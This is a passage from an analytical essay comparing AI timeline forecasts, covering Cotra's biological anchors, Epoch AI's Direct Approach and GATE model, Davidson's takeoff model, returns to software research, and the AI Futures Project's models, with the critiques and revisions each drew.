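| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
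| Short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

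Cotra gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all the anchors were far too low.

The three horizon anchors differ in how much experience a model needs before its trainers can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that completes sentences gets useful feedback within seconds, while one that learns to run long projects may have to work for weeks first. Each thousandfold increase in the experience needed raises the compute requirement about 300-fold. Cotra considered the amount of experience needed the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

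For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her direct estimate for the lifetime anchor was about 10^27 FLOP, which she raised tenfold, partly because human-made things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

### The supply of compute

Cotra then projected three trends. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double about every two years after that until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a million-fold. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit. Both the rate and the limit depended on the anchor.

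To estimate spending in 2040, she reasoned that a leading technology company, with a market value close to 1 trillion dollars, could raise several hundred billion dollars for such a project. If the final training run used between a tenth and half of that money, it could cost 100 billion dollars.

The table below is a simplified version of her calculation. It starts from her estimate that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, uses a single halving time of three years for algorithms, and leaves out the limit on algorithmic progress. Spending in 2050 is 1 per cent of American GDP, assuming GDP grows 3 per cent a year.

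| | 2025 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 4.1 × 10^20 |
| Training compute (C) | 4 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^30 | 2 × 10^32 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (A), 2020 = 1 | 3.2 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Effective compute (A × C) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^35 |

Effective compute is in units of 2020 algorithms, so it can be compared directly with the anchors. In 2040 it exceeds the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have a weight of 20 per cent. By 2050 it also exceeds the genome and medium-horizon anchors, which bring the total weight to 60 per cent. The total passes 50 per cent in about 2047, when effective compute passes the medium-horizon anchor.

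Cotra spread each anchor over several orders of magnitude, which smooths out these steps. Her model gave a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### A requirement from scaling laws

Epoch AI kept the three trends but replaced the anchors in 2023 with what it calls the Direct Approach. If a language model predicts text even slightly worse than is theoretically possible, its writing differs statistically from an expert's, and a judge who reads enough of it can tell the two apart. The closer the model's loss is to the theoretical minimum, the more text the judge needs. Epoch AI asked how low the loss must be for a model to write convincing scientific papers, then used a scaling law to estimate the training compute needed to reach that loss.

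Suppose a human judge must read a whole paper, about 5,600 tokens, to become 90 per cent sure who wrote it. Epoch AI's central guess is that people need 53 times as much text as an ideal statistician, who would therefore need about 106 tokens. Moving from even odds to 9 to 1 takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. Each token supplies on average as much evidence as the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss, so that gap must be about 2.2/106, or 0.021. With the constants Epoch AI used, training a model to that loss takes at least about 2 × 10^30 FLOP.

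The compute requirement is extremely sensitive to the length of the text. If the judge must read ten times as much, the gap must be ten times smaller, which requires about 3 million times as much compute under the same scaling law. Epoch AI's 80 per cent interval for the length, based on an internal poll, is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The Direct Approach avoids a doubtful analogy with the brain, but its compute requirement is still very uncertain.

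Epoch AI treated the result as a soft upper bound, because the same ability may be achievable with less compute, and shifted its distribution towards lower values. Its own projections of spending, hardware and algorithms gave a median date of 2029, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI presented this as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its overall view.

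### Forecast and measured inputs

Two retrospectives compare projections like Cotra's with later data. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, collected measured growth rates from Epoch AI. In the table below, Cotra's rates are the ones she expected after 2025.

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra's forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
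| Training compute | 1.9 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.3 to 2.6 | about 12 |

Genewein and colleagues give similar measured rates, with compute for the largest runs growing about fourfold a year over the last decade. Training compute has grown faster than spending and price together explain because developers also train for longer, a factor Cotra's model left out. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), puts the forecast growth of effective compute at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold. His forecast figure is higher than the product of Cotra's rates but about a third of the actual rate.

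The table is somewhat unfair to Cotra, who expected spending to rise very quickly until 2025 and only then to slow. Her forecast of training compute in 2025 was good. She expected a run costing 1 billion dollars and using about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate of 400 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and other estimates put its compute above 10^26 FLOP. But Cotra's rates imply that A rose about threefold between 2020 and 2025, compared with 243-fold at the measured rate.

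Training compute has since become a less reliable guide. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) cites an estimate that GPT-5 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about two and a half times GPT-4's total and well below GPT-4.5's. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

### Which errors moved the date

The simplified calculation lets one input be replaced at a time. Every row below uses the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 FLOP as the requirement. "Measured compute growth" means that compute grows 4.5-fold a year from 2025 until spending reaches 1 per cent of American GDP, and then only as fast as GDP and chip prices allow.

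| Inputs replaced with measured rates | Supply reaches the requirement in about |
|---|---|
| None | 2047 |
| Compute growth after 2025 | 2040 |
| Algorithmic efficiency since 2020 | 2032 |
| Both | 2030 |

Algorithmic efficiency alone accounts for about 15 of the 17 years. Faster spending matters less because it soon reaches the cap. But this result depends on leaving out Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. The measured rate implies a gain of more than 500,000-fold from 2020 to 2032, which her limits might not have allowed.

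Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her chief source was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time because she thought researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined benchmark than on transformative work. Keeping the 16-month figure would have moved the date in the simplified calculation from 2047 to 2039. Alexander attributes much of the error to Cotra's reliance on AlexNet's accuracy, which was an easy target.

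Alexander writes that Crox's measured growth rates move the date to 2030 in Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which the next section describes. Crox reports that the growth rates alone moved it only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, assuming that 2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox's mean of 2030 also includes slower and faster scenarios. The agreement between measured inputs and current expectations therefore depends partly on a new estimate of the requirement, which nobody can check until the technology exists.

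Errors in the inputs can also push the date later. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the median answers from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters into Cotra's model, which moved the median date to about 2090. Most of the difference arose because the superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly, doubling only every 8.4 years, and the price of compute to fall more slowly. They also expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost 35 million dollars, a figure that developers had already passed by 2023. They were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithmic progress, for which they expected a halving time of 1.6 years.

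### Yudkowsky's objection and Cotra's defence

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the method. He argued that the computation in a brain or in evolution is very weak evidence of when AI will arrive, because engineers will build it differently. His essay, an imaginary dialogue, opens with Moravec's failed forecast for 2010. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, since researchers would probably discover a better approach before the brute-force one became affordable.

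Cotra defends the anchors as a way to estimate a soft upper bound on AI's arrival date, not as a description of how AI will be built. Training one enormous model is a brute-force route that resembles how developers already work, so she takes the year in which they can afford it as the bound. She also thought her model overstated the chance of arrival by very early dates, because it ignored obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance by later dates, because researchers would find other routes. However, an upper bound is consistent with almost any earlier date, and Cotra also adopted the model's median as her own.

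Alexander notes that no new approach has replaced deep learning and that effective compute has remained a useful measure of progress. But he says Yudkowsky was right that the Bio Anchors forecast erred toward long timelines, because timelines could be short either if deep learning succeeded quickly or if something replaced it. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that reasoning models, which spend more compute while answering, are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since they let developers improve models without the usual increase in training compute. One commenter replies that the gain is limited, because compute spent on answering soon costs more than hiring people.

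They also disagree about the evolution anchor. Nematodes account for more than 90 per cent of its computation. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. *Contra* answers that if a process produces an absurd estimate, there is little reason to trust its more sensible ones.

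An error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date less when the supply of compute grows faster. At Cotra's rates for the 2040s, a thousandfold error moves the date by about ten years. At the measured rates, if they continue, it moves the date by less than three years.

### Cotra's revised dates

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of its arrival by 2030 to 15 per cent. Her main reason was that she now thought a model would be transformative if it could automate most AI research. She had previously assumed that it would have to do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially in science. Automating AI research would take a smaller model and training tasks with quicker feedback.

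She also corrected the price of compute. Newer chips were two to three times more powerful than her reference chip, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price, and developers used about half of their chips' capacity rather than the third she had assumed. Together these meant that her 2020 starting value for FLOP per dollar was nearly ten times too low. The correction may have been too large, since her original trend gives 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023 and the corrected one about 2 × 10^18, while Epoch AI's model used 4 × 10^17 for that year.

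By January 2026, in predictions on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance to near-full automation of AI research by the end of that year.

### Several growth rates at once

Splitting the forecast into inputs made its errors easy to find. Someone who had extrapolated a single index of AI progress from 2020 could have seen that the extrapolation was wrong, but not that algorithms were the main reason. Researchers could also replace Cotra's rates one by one and keep the rest of the model, as Crox did with Davidson's version.

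The disadvantage is that errors in growth rates compound. *Contra* compares the method to a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies several guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of four to five. An error in a growth rate is worse, because it multiplies the result again every year.

If three inputs each have an annual growth factor 1.2 times what the forecaster expects, their product after ten years is about 240 times larger than forecast. If the three errors were instead independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the typical miss would be a factor of about 24. Cotra's errors in the growth rates were all in the same direction.

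That probably happened because the inputs are linked. As AI became more valuable, companies spent more on both chips and researchers. Gundlach and colleagues also found that faster growth in compute raises measured A. A forecaster who treats these inputs as independent will expect errors to cancel when they are more likely to add up.

Cotra also used fixed halving times for price and algorithmic requirements, and put most of the uncertainty into the anchors. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that this made the model overconfident. In the simplified calculation, varying the halving time of algorithmic requirements from eight months to three years moves the date from about 2033 to 2047, even with the compute requirement held fixed.

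## The Full Takeoff Model and GATE: adding automated research

Cotra assumed that chips and algorithms would improve at rates fixed in advance. But if AI systems take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, each improvement helps produce the next. The forecaster then has to calculate the growth rates instead of assuming them. Tom Davidson did this in his Full Takeoff Model, described in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He mainly wanted to estimate the length of takeoff, which he defined as the time between AI that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

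### The parts of the Full Takeoff Model

Like Cotra, Davidson starts from a compute requirement. He assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce this amount. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His median estimate of this requirement is 10^36 FLOP.

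He then estimates how much less compute is needed for AI that can do only 20 per cent of the tasks, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. His best guess is 10,000 times less, or 10^32 FLOP, but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million times less plausible. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, AI counts as able to do a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work within a year to use AI for it. Automating the task also requires enough chips to run the number of AI copies needed to replace the people doing it.

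The evidence on the size of this gap is weak. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a neural network three times larger takes about ten times as much compute to train, which suggests a small gap. But AI is much better at some tasks than others. Since 1700, people have automated most of the work done then, using machines that could not do the rest, so AI might also automate 20 per cent of tasks long before it automates all of them.

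The next part combines the work of people and AI. Davidson divides research into tasks and uses a CES function (short for constant elasticity of substitution), which in its simplest form is

output = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here x is the amount of work done on a task, and ρ (rho) measures how well one task can make up for another. If ρ is negative, neglected tasks hold back the total. Suppose ρ is −0.5 and AI supplies unlimited work on a third of the tasks. Those tasks drop out of the average, and output rises to (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25 times its old level. If the people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, output rises to about 3.4 times its old level. Davidson guessed that automating 20 per cent of AI research tasks would speed up research about 1.3-fold, and automating 40 per cent about 1.8-fold.

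Research effort then enters the research production law, which has one equation for algorithms and another for chips. Davidson estimated from data on graphics chips that each doubling of cumulative research has doubled the computation per dollar about five times. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar and spending gives effective compute, as in Cotra's forecast. As effective compute rises, AI automates more tasks, which adds to research effort.

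Davidson built up his estimate of takeoff in steps:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| With AI doing part of the research | 5 years |
| Median of simulations with randomly drawn parameters | 3 years |

In the simple version, effective compute grows about 3-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude, so four orders of magnitude take eight years. The simulations give a shorter takeoff partly because some have a low compute requirement, which leaves less room for a large gap, and partly because they allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. The 10th and 90th percentiles for takeoff length in the simulations are 0.8 and 12.5 years.

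### The forecast of 2040 and the update

The Full Takeoff Model put AGI in 2040 with Davidson's chosen settings, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The median of the simulations was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave with the same compute requirements. Updating the inputs for the faster growth in compute and algorithms moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Crox's update in the previous section is one example, though it also lowered the compute requirement.

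The measured growth rates also shorten takeoff. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, it would cross Davidson's gap in 3.7 years without help from AI. His largest known errors therefore concern growth from people spending more, and are weak evidence about whether he modelled automated research correctly.

### GATE and the wider economy

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, also calculates how much the world should invest in AI. *GATE* (2025) describes an imaginary planner who runs the world economy to maximize people's consumption over time. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and divides the chips between training AI and running it. More effective compute automates more tasks, and the planner invests part of the extra output in more compute.

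By default, AI can do 10 per cent of the economy's tasks at the start of 2025, and full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure taken from Cotra's report. From about 10^30.5 FLOP, the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, reaching 55 per cent at 10^33.5 FLOP. Running a model for longer can replace some of the training. In GATE, using 100 times more compute to run a model has the same effect as using 10 times more to train it, and the maximum gain is about 300-fold.

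With its median parameters, GATE gives AGI in 2034. Assuming the maximum gain from running the AI for longer, a training run of about 10^34 effective FLOP would then be enough for AGI. That is 200 million times the largest run at the start of 2025, so effective compute would have to grow about eightfold a year, somewhat slower than its recent rate.

The investment behind this date is much less realistic. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would invest 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, about 24 per cent of world output. When they assumed that companies capture only part of the value of their research and that investors doubt full automation is possible, the planner still invested about 15 per cent of output. With GATE's default settings, the world economy grows 23 per cent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI describes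 GATE's results as conditional forecasts rather than its own views.

The date is probably too late because GATE appears to leave out five years of algorithmic progress. Cotra's requirement assumes the algorithms of 2020, but GATE measures algorithmic efficiency from 2025. If efficiency tripled each year, that progress would cut the requirement 243-fold and bring the date forward by two to three years.

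GATE also differs from the Full Takeoff Model in how AI affects research. Its law for software is

g_A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ × (limit factor)

Here, I is spending on software research and θ is a constant. The limit factor falls from 1 to 0 as algorithms approach a ceiling, which is 10,000 times their 2025 efficiency by default. After a 100-fold gain, progress is half as fast as it would be without a ceiling. Because the research input is money, better AI speeds up research mainly by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho write that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 per cent. GATE is therefore a poor tool for studying a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips.

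### The condition for self-accelerating progress

As the first section showed, if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β. Forecasters write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to software research. If r = 1, A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, A keeps growing, but its growth rate falls.

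Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. If this ratio is below 1, the doubling times form a geometric series with a finite sum, so growth is hyperbolic.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, illustrates both sides of the threshold with automated researchers who each write one paper a month. At first, the chips can run one researcher, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one case and 1.5 times as many in the other.

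| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed (×3) | Time | Papers needed (×1.5) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

In this example λ is 1, because twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. The papers needed per doubling therefore grow by a factor of 2^β. If that factor is 3, β is 1.58 and r is 0.63. If it is 1.5, β is 0.58 and r is 1.71. The doubling times in the last column add up to at most 2/(1 − 0.75), or 8 months.

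Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software takes one month to double when AI first automates all the research, and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days. Physical limits must eventually stop this, but nobody knows how far away they are.

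### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Most of the estimates that Forethought collects come from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
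| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most estimates are above 1, but the evidence is weaker than you would expect from how many there are. Eth and Davidson derived the last figure by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, and they warn against relying on it. Chess is the only field with an estimate below 1, and *GATE* takes its value of λ from the chess program Stockfish because the Stockfish data were by far the best.

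Eth and Davidson raised the estimates to between 1 and 4 because the data leave out gains from post-training and new capabilities. They then lowered them to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing number of chips for experiments.

In a later paper, Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which gives a 58 per cent chance (ln 3.6/ln 9) that r is above 1. They also assume that r falls as software approaches a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate AI research. In their simulations, replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that software alone would then produce more than three years' worth of AI progress within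 a year, and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' worth.

The estimated acceleration depends on λ, the return to extra research labour, as well as r. At r = 1.2 and λ = 1, each doubling takes 89 per cent as long as the one before. At Davidson and Houlden's median λ of only 0.3, each takes 97 per cent as long, so progress accelerates slowly and most of the early gain comes from the initial jump in research effort.

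In the long run, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort, so any error in measured algorithmic progress carries over to r. Ho and colleagues estimated that A for language models grew 2.8-fold a year, while the experiment that retrained old designs on old data gave 1.57-fold. Using the lower figure for the same research effort would cut r by more than half.

### The compute bottleneck

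Automated researchers also need to run experiments, and a company with a fixed stock of chips cannot keep running more of them. To include this, a forecaster can use the formula with which Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to their time-horizon model. Research effort X depends on labour L and experiment compute E:

X = L^α × E^(1−α)

If E is constant and L grows in proportion to A, then X grows as A^α. The condition for acceleration becomes α × λ/β > 1, so compute's share of research lowers the returns.

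Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes this correction. Their median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so λ/β is 2.4 before the correction. Cunningham and colleagues, who counted staff and compute together as research effort, found a ratio of about 1. With α = 0.5, that would give r = 0.5, well below the threshold. The estimates differ partly because Davidson and Houlden count new capabilities as well as efficiency, but nobody has measured how much those capabilities add.

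The formula also assumes that labour can always make up for some lack of compute. The CES function allows other possibilities:

X = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is below 1, the gains from extra labour have an upper limit. The table shows what happens when labour grows 1,000-fold and compute stays fixed.

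| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 270 times | none |

GATE's default σ is 0.61, but it applies to tasks across the whole economy. For AI research, the estimates conflict. Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, described in the first section, puts σ well above 1, but in their version based on the largest-scale experiments, labour and compute are complements. Davidson and Houlden assumed that σ is exactly 1, as did Tadepalli.

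One reply to the objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a researcher can train a model as capable as GPT-3 on a laptop, the same chips can run many more experiments of that kind. Suppose the number of possible experiments grows in proportion to A, as the number of automated researchers does. Then both inputs to the CES function double whenever A doubles, so X doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition is again λ/β > 1.

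This reply fails if the useful experiments are always about as large as the biggest training run, because a company with fixed chips can run only a limited number of those, however efficient its algorithms are. The disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They also expect automated researchers to design better experiments, stop failing ones early, and work on prompting and other techniques that need little compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable past inventions saved more compute at larger scales, so they would have seemed less valuable in small experiments. Eth and Davidson themselves suspect that researchers may have found easy gains each time they reached a new scale, and a company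 with fixed chips would no longer reach new scales.

Training time is a separate obstacle, because a leading model can take months to train and even very fast researchers might have to wait for each new generation. Eth and Davidson reply that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, it could train a model with 10 times the effective compute in a third of the time. Each new model would then improve by less than it could have, which lowers the effective value of r. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

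## The AI Futures Model and its eight-parameter simplification

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both start from an assumed compute requirement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to derive that requirement from measured trends in what AI can do. Since April 2025 it has published several versions of its model, and the trend the group relies on most has changed from time horizon to coding uplift.

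### The timelines model behind AI 2027

The group's first model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. The model estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland, who built much of the model, defines this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* as an AI as productive as the company's human coders would be if there were 30 copies of each, all working 30 times as fast.

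The simpler of its two methods extrapolated METR's 80 per cent time horizon from 15 minutes in early 2025. The first doubling took 4.5 months. The forecasters gave 45 per cent of the weight to an ordinary exponential and 45 per cent to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. On the faster curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

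Two forecasters set the threshold for a superhuman coder, one at a horizon of one and a half months of work and the other at ten years. The first is about 10 doublings away and takes 29 months to reach, and the second is about 16 doublings away and takes 37 months. The 80-fold longer threshold therefore adds less than eight months, whereas it would add 28 on the exponential curve. The model then shortened these times further, on the assumption that AI would speed up AI research along the way.

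In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticised this model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time for n doublings can never exceed 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at that point whatever its starting value, and it crosses any finite threshold before then. An AI that began with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years would still reach it before the end of 2029. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

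The 10 per cent figure had a very large effect on the forecast, but the forecasters attached no uncertainty to it. Lifland told AXRP that they picked it because it seemed roughly reasonable. Past data could not have determined the right figure. When titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data, both matched it closely, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months.

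titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its normal speed, as though AI tools had been slowing researchers down. The group's preferred second method had a different problem. Its write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, the machine-learning benchmark, but the code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those dates.

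### The reply and a corrected speed-up

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the forecasters defended the model against the nanosecond example by arguing that the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. This answers the example, but the forecast date still depends mainly on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent figure.

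They also defended the curve's shape with the two usual arguments, that a fully capable AI would have an infinite horizon and that very long projects need few extra skills. titotal finds a literally infinite horizon unreasonable, because a person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. Lifland later tested the curve by intuitively estimating how hard successive doublings would be, without yet knowing what his estimates implied. He concluded that the curve bent too early, since he expected doublings to become clearly easier only at horizons of weeks to months. He kept its form anyway, because he found nothing better that was equally simple.

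The strange result for 2022 came from a bug. The code gave AI a speed-up factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the superhuman coder, and it interpolated between them geometrically. Halfway there the factor was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to subtract 1 first, so that the code would interpolate the gain rather than the whole factor:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The corrected factor never falls below 1, however far back one runs the model. Lifland reasoned that going from a 10 per cent speed-up to 20 per cent is about as hard as going from 100 per cent to 200 per cent. The group later based its preferred forecast on the same quantity, the speed-up factor minus 1.

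Fixing this bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections together, including some prompted by another critic, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to 30 per cent.

### The December 2025 model

The group replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes in three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, a weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, reached when a leading company would rather lose its human engineers than its coding AIs. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The third runs from there to superintelligence,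 and its speed depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's parameters, it does in 38 per cent of simulations.

In the first stage the time horizon does not give a date directly. It sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs:

1. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute must grow for the horizon to double once from its present value.
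2. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, written d, sets the effort for later doublings. Each needs d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the one before. If d is 1, the horizon is a power of effective compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model. If d is below 1, the doublings get easier.
3. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder must have and adds up the effective compute for all the doublings in between.
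4. The model projects effective compute year by year and finds when it reaches that total. Training compute follows an assumed path, and algorithmic efficiency follows a research production law in which AI adds to coding labour.

With Lifland's median parameters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one predicted it in December 2031. Little of this five-year delay came from new data. About two years came from the new model's smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, the growth of algorithmic efficiency would permanently double, and it did not account for ideas becoming harder to find. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another year, and so did counting experiment compute as a research input. Changes to parameters, mostly those governing the time horizon, added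 the remaining year.

### One parameter and two decades

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon study, counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and found that changing d alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

A calculation illustrates the sensitivity, assuming that the 80 per cent horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, and effective compute grows at a steady rate. An Automated Coder requires a horizon of three working years, or 6,000 hours, which is about 12.6 doublings away.

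| Doubling difficulty growth factor, d | Time to a three-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.1 years |
| 0.92 (Lifland's median) | 3.7 years |
| 1 | 5.7 years |
| 1.1 | 10.6 years |

The range in the full model is wider partly because compute growth slows around 2030, so a slow start leads to even slower progress later. Kokotajlo reported a similar result with his own parameters. Replacing his curve with a pure exponential moved the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

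The required horizon is equally hard to determine. Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years. The answer also depends on the kind of task. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that the 50 per cent horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check than on METR's suite. He had expected it to be about four times longer. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thinks it is two or three times shorter than on the suite.

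In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier without changing the model's structure (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group had switched to METR's newer task suite and added recent models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

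In the simple calculation, with d at 0.92, Kokotajlo's two changes cut the wait from 45 months to 30. Most of the difference comes from the change in doubling time. The shorter requirement shortens the wait by only about three months, because the last doublings on this curve are quick.

### Coding uplift as the main variable

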